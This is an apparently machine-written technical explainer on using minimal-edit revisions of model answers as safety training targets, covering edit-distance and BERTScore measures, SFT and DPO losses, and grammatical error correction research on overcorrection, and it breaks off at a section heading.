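# Minimal-edit revision as a training target for safer model outputs

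## What is a minimal-edit revision, and how does a model learn from one?

A minimal-edit revision is a corrected version of a text that changes only what must change to meet a stated standard, as in copy editing. In AI safety, the text is an answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. A model will sometimes insult someone, help with a crime or recommend something unlawful. Its developer can correct the answer, or have another model correct it, and then train the first model on the result so that its future answers are closer to the corrected one.

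Nobody has settled how much such a correction should change. A narrow correction keeps what was useful in the original and shows where the fault was, but it may leave part of the fault in place. Changing more removes harm more reliably but tends to remove good material too, and at the extreme, the model learns to refuse questions it could have answered well. Much of the evidence comes from related work. Researchers in grammatical error correction have asked annotators to fix the errors and change nothing else. Text detoxification researchers rewrite toxic messages to be non-toxic while keeping their acceptable meaning. In critique-and-revise training, a model criticizes and corrects its own answers before learning from them.

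### One draft and its corrections

Call the uncorrected answer the draft, and the person or model who corrects it the reviser. Suppose a shop owner asks a model how to interview applicants for shift work, and the draft contains this sentence:

> Those silly girls with small kids always call in sick, so ask them about childcare first.

The smallest plausible correction takes out the insult:

> Women with small kids always call in sick, so ask them about childcare first.

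Under a standard that forbids only demeaning language, this word-level edit is minimal and sufficient. But the advice is unchanged, and an owner who follows it will question only mothers about childcare because of a stereotype. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces federal law against job discrimination. Its *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Marital Status or Number of Children* calls it "clearly discriminatory" to ask women such questions but not men. Asking fathers as well would not fix this, because the agency warns that questions about childcare arrangements may count as evidence of intent to discriminate even when employers ask both sexes.

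A standard that forbids discriminatory advice therefore forces the reviser down to the claim:

> Some applicants cannot work every shift, so ask all of them about availability first.

This claim-level edit removes the stereotype and has the owner ask everyone about availability, which is what the owner needed to know, instead of childcare. It keeps the practical tip of raising the subject early and the legitimate worry that somebody has to cover the shifts. It is also a minimal edit, but under a stricter standard, so calling an edit "minimal" means little without naming the standard.

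In a rewrite, the reviser can rephrase the whole text as long as its acceptable meaning stays. One rewrite of the draft would be "Since shifts need reliable cover, start each interview by checking which hours the applicant can work." A rewrite differs from a minimal edit in how much the reviser is allowed to change, so a reviser who is free to rewrite everything may still return nearly the same sentence.

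A replacement does not depend on the draft's wording, and the reviser can write one without reading the draft. It can be a refusal ("I cannot advise you on choosing between applicants") or a fresh answer ("Ask every applicant the same questions about the duties of the job").

The word-level edit leaves residual harm, meaning harm still present after the correction. The refusal is an over-modification, meaning it changes more than was needed to remove the harm. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) reports residual harm after local edits of toxic messages and over-modification after freer edits.

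Published training pipelines range from minimal edits to full replacements, and the terms they use don't always match what they do. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, aim for minimal edits by having a stronger model revise a weaker model's answers. In Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators picked the better of two answers and, for some prompts, then improved it by editing it directly or by prompting the model with feedback. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, train on triples of prompt, harmful response and "correction", but they build the triples by matching a harmful answer with a safe answer to the same prompt from another source. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with a psychology question, the harmful answer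 starts to offer tips on manipulation, and the "correction" is a polite offer to help that replaces the harmful answer rather than editing it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also trains on replacements. An instruction-tuned model writes new answers to harmful prompts, explaining the harm and redirecting the user instead of giving a stock refusal.

### Whose meaning should survive

Detoxification researchers mostly work on messages written by other people, who have a stake in the text. The goal, as Park puts it, is to avoid changing the speaker's intended content unnecessarily. If the hiring sentence came from a manager's post in a staff forum, a moderation tool that replaced it with the claim-level edit would attribute to the manager an opinion the manager does not hold. Unless the moderator removed the post, the word-level edit might be the most they could fairly do.

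A model's own draft has no author whose stance needs protecting, so the revision can delete the false generalization about mothers. It should keep whatever helps the person who asked: the point about shifts, the advice to raise it early, and anything sound in the rest of the answer. A rater in a detoxification study who marks down a rewrite for distorting the speaker's view is therefore applying a standard that only partly carries over to safety training.

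A revision that stays near a model's draft may still be easier for the model to learn from. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) have annotators mark the passages they dislike, then have the model that wrote the answer revise them. Because the revised text still comes from that model, the researchers hope fine-tuning can teach the model to produce it unaided.

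### Measuring closeness and harm

The commonest measure of closeness is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A program finds it by comparing ever longer openings of the two texts. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ words of one and the first $j$ words of the other, then

$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\},$$

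where $c$ is 0 if word $i$ of the first text equals word $j$ of the second, and 1 otherwise. The three options stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. An opening of length zero lies $n$ insertions away from an opening of $n$ words.

The hiring draft has 16 words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the word-level edit deletes "those" and "silly" and replaces "girls" with "women", for a distance of 3. The claim-level edit keeps none of the ten words before "so", which takes six substitutions and four deletions. It also inserts "all" and "of" and replaces "childcare" with "availability", for a distance of 13.

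Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. It ignores word order. The draft shares 13 of 17 words with the word-level edit, an overlap of 0.76, and 5 of 25 with the claim-level edit, an overlap of 0.20.

| Text | Words | Edit distance from draft | Jaccard overlap with draft | Advises asking mothers about childcare |
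|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16 | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| Word-level edit | 14 | 3 | 0.76 | yes |
| Claim-level edit | 14 | 13 | 0.20 | no |
| Rewrite | 16 | 16 | 0.00 | no |
| Replacement (refusal) | 8 | 16 | 0.00 | no |
| Replacement (fresh answer) | 12 | 16 | 0.08 | no |

The correction closest to the draft is the only one that keeps the discriminatory advice. At the other end of the table, the rewrite and the refusal have identical scores, although the rewrite gives the owner usable help and the refusal gives none. Even among acceptable corrections, making fewer edits does not always mean losing less of the content. "Ask them about availability first" is 12 operations from the draft, one fewer than the claim-level edit, because it drops the reason for asking.

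The distances above count words, whereas D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count characters over whole answers. Their minimally revised answers differ from the drafts by 1,108 characters on average, with a Jaccard overlap of 43 percent. Two answers sampled independently from the same model differ by 1,258 characters and overlap by 39 percent. They describe their revisions as the closest pairs "by a wide margin", which is accurate when compared with answers that a stronger model wrote from scratch (1,607 characters, 24 percent) but overstates the difference from the independent samples. They told their reviser to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, and a reviser with that many goals will change a lot even if the revision is meant to be minimal. The two measures can also disagree. In the same comparison, pairs of answers from assorted other models have the lowest overlap, 18 percent, but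 a smaller character distance than the pairs with the stronger model's answer. Edit distance tends to grow with the length of the texts in a way that Jaccard overlap does not.

Neither measure recognizes a paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of "people like foreign cars", which word-matching scores rate as nearer to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares meanings by way of embeddings. A neural network converts every token into a list of numbers that reflects how the token is used in its sentence, and the cosine similarity of two such lists measures how nearly they point in the same direction. Every token is then matched with its most similar counterpart in the other text. If the draft has $m$ tokens and the correction $n$, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the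 draft and token $j$ of the correction, then

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,s_{ij},\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,s_{ij},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Recall, $R$, measures how much of the draft has a counterpart in the correction. Precision, $P$, measures how much of the correction has a counterpart in the draft, and $F$ combines the two. The scores can run from −1 to 1, but in practice they fall in a narrower range. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version that replaces $R$ with $(R-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score over a million random sentence pairs. Park reports the raw scores, which are the software's default, so a gap of a few hundredths between two kinds of correction may reflect a larger difference than it seems to. A high score is good only if the draft deserved keeping, because preserving a harmful claim raises the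 score just as preserving a harmless one does.

Researchers usually measure harm separately with a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how offensive a text is. The standard one has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Detoxification studies subtract the corrected text's score from the original's and call the difference toxicity reduction.

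The meaning of the score is less clear. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service scores short texts without their context, and the score doesn't measure any real-world quantity, such as severity or the share of readers who would object. The service systematically misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge, yet in Jigsaw's early tests it rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without notice. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic.

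The word-level edit of the hiring advice contains no rude words, so a classifier built to detect rudeness would probably pass it. Detoxification results based on Perspective scores show that a text has become less offensive in tone, but not that it has become safe. Researchers will soon be unable to recompute those scores, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

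### Training on a correction

The plainest use of a corrected answer is as the target in supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the model gives that answer to that prompt. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, in its usual form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

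Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the corrected answer, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of all such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over that set. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights answers $x$ with $y$. Since a model writes token by token, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Meta's team, like most, computes the loss only on the answer's tokens.

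The draft does not appear in this formula. A model trained this way on the claim-level edit is never shown what was wrong, and the loss treats the words the reviser kept and changed the same way. The size of the edit matters only indirectly, through the probability the model already assigns to each word. The kept words came from the model, so it probably assigns them high probability, and such words add little to the loss. A word with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1, while a word with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Most of the training signal from a minimal edit should therefore come from the changed words, whereas a replacement in someone else's style spreads it over the whole answer.

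Preference training also uses the draft. The developer forms a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. Here the correction is marked as better than the draft. The most widely used method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from an older method, in which developers train a reward model to score answers as people would, and then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from its starting point. The ideal result of the older method is a model that gives an answer $y$ a probability equal to the starting model's probability times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized.

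Solved for the reward, this gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, makes the chance that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The prompt term cancels in that difference, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

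$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad g_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ (the correction) and the other is $y_l$ (the draft); $\mathcal{D}$ now holds prompts with their pairs. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, so $g_\theta(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each training step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

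The loss depends only on the difference between $g_\theta$ for the correction and $g_\theta$ for the draft, so it can fall even when the correction becomes less probable. At the start, the model equals its reference copy, $g_\theta$ is 0 for both answers, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Meta chose for Llama 3, the loss falls to about 0.63 if the correction becomes twice as probable and the draft half as probable. It falls to the same value if the correction becomes half as probable and the draft an eighth as probable. A fall in the probability of the preferred answer during preference training, with the lost probability going to other answers, is called likelihood displacement. To guard against it, the Llama 3 team adds the supervised loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.2.

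An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so any opening that the two answers share adds the same amount to both and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Shared words after the first difference do not cancel exactly, because the model predicts them from different preceding text. The two answers in the hiring pair differ at the first word, so nothing cancels exactly, even though the word-level edit keeps 13 of the draft's 16 words.

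Corrections fit the assumptions behind DPO imperfectly. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study people who edit a writing assistant's output for their own use, and point out that only the draft is sampled from the model, whereas in the usual setup both answers are. To recover the Bradley–Terry model, they assume a "balance equation", in which the ratio of how often people turn answer A into answer B to how often they turn B into A equals the ratio in which an ideal model would favor B over A. This is a reasonable idealization of someone polishing an email. It may fit badly when a reviser only applies a rule against demeaning words, since an ideal model might rate the word-level edit hardly better than the draft. CH-Wang and colleagues raise a related doubt, that a revision shows that an answer probably improved but not by how much.

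One correction can provide both a supervised target and preference pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues turn each annotated answer into a chain of versions that fixes one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. The last version can be the supervised target. The first and last versions can form a preference pair, as can any two neighboring versions; 277 answers yielded 1,303 neighboring pairs. Meta's edited answers give a three-way ranking, with the edited answer first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one last.

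A corrector model takes a different route. Ji and colleagues leave the drafting model alone and train a second, usually smaller model to turn drafts into corrections:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Aligner}}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_o,y_c)\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[\log\mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_o,x)\big].$$

The corrector is $\mu$, with weights $\phi$; $y_o$ is the draft, $y_c$ the corrected answer, and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of triples. This is the supervised loss with the draft moved into the input, so the model can learn what to keep. Ji and colleagues encourage this with a warm-up phase in which the correct output is a copy of the draft. *Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same scheme sentence by sentence, copying sentences that are fine and rewriting those that are not. Because a corrector learns from its triples, one trained on the unrelated safe answers of Campbell and colleagues gets little training in copying.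 The drafting model keeps producing the same unsafe drafts unless the developer also trains it on the corrected answers, which Ji and colleagues propose as a further step.

Misra and colleagues use edit distance as a training signal, penalizing the distance between the model's draft and the user's version so that people need to edit its drafts less. This is sensible for style, but for safety it would confuse the size of an edit with the seriousness of the error, since a wrong digit in a drug dose takes only one substitution to fix. A separate design choice is whether an objective should weigh harm against the amount of change or treat harm as a fixed constraint.

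### Small edits and small updates

A minimal-edit revision is a small change to a text. It is easily confused with a small change to a model's weights because researchers also use the word "edit" in "knowledge editing", which means altering a model's weights so that it gives, say, a new answer to one factual question. The size of a weight edit can be measured by the Frobenius norm of $\Delta W$, the difference between a weight matrix after and before the edit. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which updates with a large norm were associated with overfitting and weaker generalization.

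How far the weights move in training depends on the number of examples, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and how low a probability the model assigns to the targets. The number of words a reviser changed doesn't determine it, so thousands of three-word edits, repeated over many passes, can move a model a long way. The $\beta$ in DPO restrains how far the new model's output probabilities move from those of its reference copy, which is different from both the size of the edits and the change in the weights.

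Developers can also limit which weight changes are possible. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it to give $W=W_0+AB$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8 percent of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. The entries of $AB$ can still be large, so training few numbers does not guarantee that $AB$ has a small norm. Campbell and colleagues' correctors build on LoRA, so their addition to the weights is compact, but their training targets often discard the draft altogether.

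## What has grammatical error correction learned from asking for minimal edits?

Grammatical error correction is the task of automatically fixing mistakes in a text, usually one written by a language learner. The field's test sets pair learners' sentences with human corrections, so researchers can count both the mistakes a system misses and the unnecessary changes it makes. Researchers disagree about whether the goal should be minimal edits, which fix only what is clearly wrong, or fluency edits, which may rephrase a sentence until it reads as if a native speaker had written it.

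### Grammatical or natural

Minimal editing began as a teaching aid in early systems that gave learners feedback. The annotators who built the test data labeled each mistake with a code for its type, such as a wrong preposition. In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016) argued that the codes led annotators to look for mistakes that were easy to classify and to leave awkward phrasing unchanged. One of their examples is "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." Changing "shorten" to "shortened" fixes the verb, but a native speaker still wouldn't write the sentence. Their fluent version is "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us."

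To compare minimal edits with fluency edits, Sakaguchi and colleagues had three experts (all co-authors of the paper) and 14 crowd workers correct about 1,300 sentences by students in Singapore. For minimal edits, the instruction was "Make the smallest number of changes so that each sentence is grammatical." For fluency edits, people could change whatever they needed to. The experts made about four changes per sentence under this second instruction, and the crowd workers made about seven. Native speakers preferred the fluent versions to the minimal ones, and the researchers urged the field to make fluency its goal.

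Some of the fluent versions changed much more than fluency. One student wrote that families may feel hurt when they learn of a genetic disorder among them, and a crowd worker changed the disorder to "familial genetic defectiveness", which is harsher than anything in the original. A safety reviser with the same freedom could add harm in the same way.

Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault (2017) then built *JFLEG*, a fluency test set of 1,511 learner sentences with four human corrections of each. The corrections change an average of 13 characters, compared with 6 in the Singapore data. Systems ranked differently on the new set. On the minimal-edit corrections of the Singapore sentences, a system called AMU scored 49.5 and a neural system called CAMB16 scored 39.9. On JFLEG, by the same measure, CAMB16 scored 50.8 and AMU 43.2, and human judges put CAMB16 first. The two sets contain different sentences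 by different learners, so the type of correction may not explain the whole reversal.

CAMB16 also changed the writer's meaning more often than any other system, in 15 of the 100 sentences that Napoles and colleagues examined. One learner wrote "First, advertissment make me to buy some thing unplanly." CAMB16 returned "First, please let me buy something bad."

### How the score picks a winner

To score a system, researchers compare its edits with those in a human correction, called the reference. Precision, $P$, is the share of the system's edits that match the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's edits that the system also makes. The F-score combines them, with a number $\beta$ that sets how much recall matters:

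$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2P+R}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,c}{(1+\beta^2)\,c+u+\beta^2m}.$$

In the second form, $c$ is the number of correct edits, $u$ the number of unneeded edits and $m$ the number of missed errors. Most work on minimal edits uses $\beta=0.5$. Since $\beta^2$ is then 0.25, one unneeded edit weighs as much in the denominator as four missed errors. With $\beta=2$, one missed error weighs as much as four unneeded edits. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) explain in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* that the field uses $\beta=0.5$ because it regards a wrong suggestion as worse than an overlooked mistake. That makes sense for teaching, where a learner may trust the tool and stop using a phrase that was correct.

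Suppose two systems correct a text with 100 errors. System A makes 50 edits, of which 40 are right. System B makes 140 edits, of which 70 are right.

| System | Correct edits | Unneeded edits | Missed errors | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 60 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

A scores higher on F0.5 but lower on F2 and on F1, which weighs the two kinds of mistake equally. The ranking changes at a $\beta$ of about 0.84. The systems are the same in every column, so calling A better assumes that an unneeded edit is worse than a missed error.

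### When leaving an error alone pays

An edit counts as correct only if a reference contains it, and most sentences have far more good corrections than references. In *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) had crowd workers correct 52 sentences of at most 15 words, changing only what was necessary. They then estimated statistically how many further corrections people would produce if the exercise continued. The estimate averaged about 1,351 per sentence. Most of these are rare, but other annotators accepted 78 percent of the rarest corrections collected.

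So a simulated system that always corrects the way a person would gets an F0.5 of only 0.42 with two references per sentence, the usual number for the Singapore data. Two real systems scored higher, although systems generally changed far less than people did. In one set of human corrections, 36 sentences had six changed words, and no system changed six words in more than 5 sentences.

Choshen and Abend explain the timidity with an inequality. A system that suspects a phrase is wrong does better by leaving it alone whenever

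$$p_{\text{correct}}\cdot p_{\text{coverage}}<1-p_{\text{detect}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{detect}}$ is the chance that the phrase really is wrong, $p_{\text{correct}}$ the chance that the system finds a valid correction, and $p_{\text{coverage}}$ the chance that the references include that correction. Suppose the system is 70 percent sure of the error and has a 50 percent chance of finding a valid correction, and the references cover half of the valid corrections. Editing succeeds with probability 0.25 and doing nothing with probability 0.30. If the references covered every valid correction, editing would succeed with probability 0.50 and would be the better choice.

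Coverage is lowest for errors that can be corrected in many ways. Systems attempted a fair share of errors in noun plurals and determiners, which have few possible corrections, but neglected errors in the choice of nouns and verbs, which have many. No corpus had enough references to retrain a system, so the evidence that scoring causes this neglect is indirect. Choshen and Abend selected the highest-scoring of one system's 100 best candidates for each sentence. The selected candidates changed more words as the number of references grew.

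Safety corrections would have the same problem. Nearly everyone revising the hiring advice in the previous section would delete "silly", but there are dozens of good ways to repair the discriminatory claim. A developer who graded revisers against one reference correction per draft would almost always give credit for deleting the word, but would give credit for a good repair of the claim mostly by luck. Collecting more references helps only slowly. Choshen and Abend estimate that even with 20 references per sentence, a perfect grammar corrector would match one of them only about half the time.

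Judging each edit on its merits avoids the problem. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues) uses language models to check whether an edit is grammatical, faithful and fluent, and reports about 90 percent agreement with human annotators. Toxicity scores don't need references either, but they have the blind spots already described.

### Keeping a language model from editing too much

Large language models have the opposite fault from those early systems. When asked to correct a sentence, they swap synonyms and reword phrases that were fine, which the field calls overcorrection. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, measured it in six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and in the open-weight Qwen3-8B. When simply asked to correct grammar and spelling in essays from BEA-2019, a standard benchmark, every model had much higher recall than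 it did later under stricter prompts, but precision was often below 45 percent.

Some apparent overcorrection is due to errors in the references. While cleaning up the spacing in the BEA data, Staruch and colleagues noticed that their language model was also altering some of the human-corrected sentences. They checked all 284 that it had altered in the development set, the part researchers use for tuning, and judged 81 percent of the alterations necessary. The human annotators had missed those errors, so fixing them would have lowered a system's precision score. At least 5 percent of the references in that set still contained such errors.

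The easiest remedy is to ask the model to change less. Karpo and Chernodub told the models to make minimal, precise edits and not to paraphrase. Precision rose, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, the two effects nearly canceled out, and F0.5 improved by about one point.

Staruch and colleagues use fine-tuning instead, and their main finding is that training on sentences that need no correction makes a model's edits more precise. Earlier researchers often removed such sentences from the training data because their models corrected too little. When Staruch and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, only on sentences with errors, its precision on the development set was 60.7 percent. Putting the error-free sentences back raised precision to 69.0 percent and lowered recall by less than two points. They then also added every corrected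 sentence as an input to be copied unchanged, which raised precision to 71.4 percent but lowered recall by almost four more points. Ji and colleagues apply the same idea when they begin training their corrector with a copying phase.

Training can also make a model too reluctant to correct errors. Staruch and colleagues trained first on the sentences with errors and then only on correct ones, varying the learning rate of that last stage. At the lowest rate, precision was 65.9 percent and recall 58.2 percent. A rate five times higher raised precision to 79.7 percent but cut recall to 24.8 percent, so the model missed about three-quarters of the errors. An intermediate rate gave the best single-model result on the BEA test set, with a precision of 82.3 percent, a recall of 67.0 percent and an F0.5 of 78.7.

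Liang and colleagues (2025) applied preference training to individual edits instead of whole sentences, a method they call edit-wise preference optimization. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tested a Llama 2 model trained this way and found 75.8 percent precision and 64.9 percent recall. Another team had fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way and reached 72.3 percent precision and 67.4 percent recall. The comparison is rough because the teams may have used different training data, but it fits the familiar pattern of higher precision and lower recall.

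Goto and colleagues' main proposal needs no training. They have one model correct the same sentence eight times, count how often each edit appears, and apply only the edits that reach a threshold. They reason that a missing article has one obvious fix, which recurs across samples, while stylistic changes vary. Precision rose with the number of votes an edit received. On a test set with few errors, voting raised the F0.5 of Llama 3.1 8B from 22.9 to 36.9. Voting was less useful where sentences needed heavy correction, as in German learner texts, where the scores of all three models fell.

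Karpo and Chernodub found another remedy by accident, when they put several sentences into one prompt to save money. The more sentences a prompt contained, the less the models changed. Qwen3-8B left 43.8 percent of the development sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 80.7 percent in batches of 120, the largest size. About two-thirds of those sentences contain an error by Staruch and colleagues' count, so in the largest batches the model must have left nearly half of all the sentences unchanged despite their errors. Moderate batches worked best, with 5 sentences for Qwen3-8B and 15 for the strongest commercial models. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input spreads the model's attention more thinly, so that only obvious errors stand out, but they did not test this. With batches of 15 and a prompt they had tuned over many rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5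 of 78.3 on the test set, almost as high as the best fine-tuned model.

In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) prompt GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it can, deliberately encouraging overcorrection. They then pass the original sentence and the overcorrected one to a much smaller model, which produces the final version. They train this smaller model on two targets for each sentence. The first is the human correction. The second keeps only the GPT-3.5 edits that agree with the human correction and restores the learner's words everywhere else, which teaches the model to undo overcorrections. Precision on the test set rose from 51.9 to 78.0 percent, and recall fell by less than two points.

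The following table gives scores before and after each remedy on a scale of 0 to 100. The F2 score in each row can be calculated from that row's precision and recall.

| Remedy | Model and data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for minimal edits | Qwen3-8B, BEA development | 45.3 → 56.4 | 46.9 → 27.6 | 45.6 → 46.7 | 46.6 → 30.7 |
| Batches of 5 sentences | Qwen3-8B, BEA development | 57.8 → 61.2 | 29.7 → 30.2 | 48.6 → 50.7 | 32.9 → 33.6 |
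| Error-free sentences in training | Gemma 2 9B, BEA development | 60.7 → 69.0 | 58.8 → 57.1 | 60.3 → 66.2 | 59.2 → 59.2 |
| The same, plus copied corrections | Gemma 2 9B, BEA development | 60.7 → 71.4 | 58.8 → 53.4 | 60.3 → 66.9 | 59.2 → 56.3 |
| Voting over eight samples | Llama 3.1 8B, BEA test | 52.3 → 66.9 | 61.6 → 51.5 | 54.0 → 63.1 | 59.5 → 54.0 |
| Overcorrecting, then filtering | GPT-3.5 and T5-large, BEA test | 51.9 → 78.0 | 69.4 → 67.8 | 54.6 → 75.7 | 65.0 → 69.6 |

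F0.5, the score the researchers were trying to raise, improves in all six rows. F2 gets worse in three of them and doesn't change in one. The gain from batching is under one point and comes from single runs, so only overcorrecting and filtering clearly helps on both scores. Even with that method, the best choice of training targets depends on the score. Park and colleagues prefer to train the small model on both kinds of target because that gives the best F0.5, but training it on the human corrections alone gives a better F2, 70.5 against 69.6.

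### From grammar to harm

Missing a harm can be far more serious than missing a grammar mistake, which usually matters little to a reader. When the corrected answer is a training target, the model also learns whatever the reviser overlooked.

Suppose a reviser thinks a passage is harmful with probability $q$, and that editing it would remove the harm. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of $q\,C_m$, where $C_m$ is the cost of a missed harm. Editing it has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_u$, where $C_u$ is the cost of an unneeded edit. Editing is cheaper when

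$$q>\frac{C_u}{C_u+C_m}.$$

If an unneeded edit is four times as bad as a missed error, the reviser should edit only when it is at least 80 percent sure the edit is needed. That threshold falls to 20 percent if a missed error is four times as bad as an unneeded edit. Grammar researchers have good reasons to prefer precision, but a developer who copied that preference would be adopting a weighting of errors that nobody chose with harm in mind.

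Precision still matters in safety work. If a reviser cuts passages that seem 20 percent likely to be harmful, and that estimate is right, four in five of the cuts remove harmless material, and a model trained on the edited answers learns to avoid that material too. Switching to F2 would not be enough, because any F-score counts every miss equally. A reviser who catches 95 mild insults and overlooks five working recipes for poison has a recall of 95 percent. The penalty for an error would have to vary with the kind of harm, so that the reviser acts on a slight suspicion of a poison recipe but wants more evidence before cutting a blunt remark.

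Harm is also harder than grammar to fix piece by piece. Most grammar mistakes occupy a few words, and fixing four out of five makes a sentence roughly four-fifths better. But an answer that relies on a stereotype in five places may be just as discriminatory after four of them are fixed. Majority voting in particular depends on edits being separable, because it combines edits from different samples. Goto and colleagues expect voting to filter out most harmful additions, reasoning that a model rarely repeats the same harmful wording across samples, but they have not tested this. In a safety correction, the harm is usually already in the draft. If eight samples repair a stereotype in eight different ways, no repair gets enough votes and the stereotype stays.

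The other remedies also keep the original wording whenever the system is unsure. This is tolerable in grammar correction, where the original is a learner's sentence with a mistake in it, but in safety training it means keeping the unsafe draft.

The tendency to edit too much should carry over to safety revisions, since it appears across model families and persists when the prompt forbids it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revisions, which were far from minimal, may be another example. Developers who want small safety edits will probably have to train models to make them or constrain how much models can change. Staruch and colleagues' results suggest training on some harmless drafts that the reviser returns unchanged. They also suggest checking recall, because the same technique taken too far produced a model that ignored most errors.

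Overcorrecting and then filtering looks the most suitable of the grammar remedies for safety, since it searches for everything that might be wrong before it restores any of the original wording. The filter is the hard part. Park and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of sentences that people had corrected by hand, and a safety version would need human revisers to show which suspicious passages were harmless. When they used GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo as the filter instead, with tags showing which words had been replaced, added or removed, precision fell further.

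## Do local edits make toxic text safe?

A local edit changes only the offending words of a text. In detoxification, this often removes the rudeness but not the attack. When Park had people compare local edits with free rewrites of the same toxic sentences, they preferred the free rewrite more than twice as often, mostly because it removed more of the harm. But free rewriting can change what the writer meant. Both failures are hard to measure, partly because the standard datasets consist mainly of sentences that a small edit can fix.

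### How people rewrite toxic sentences

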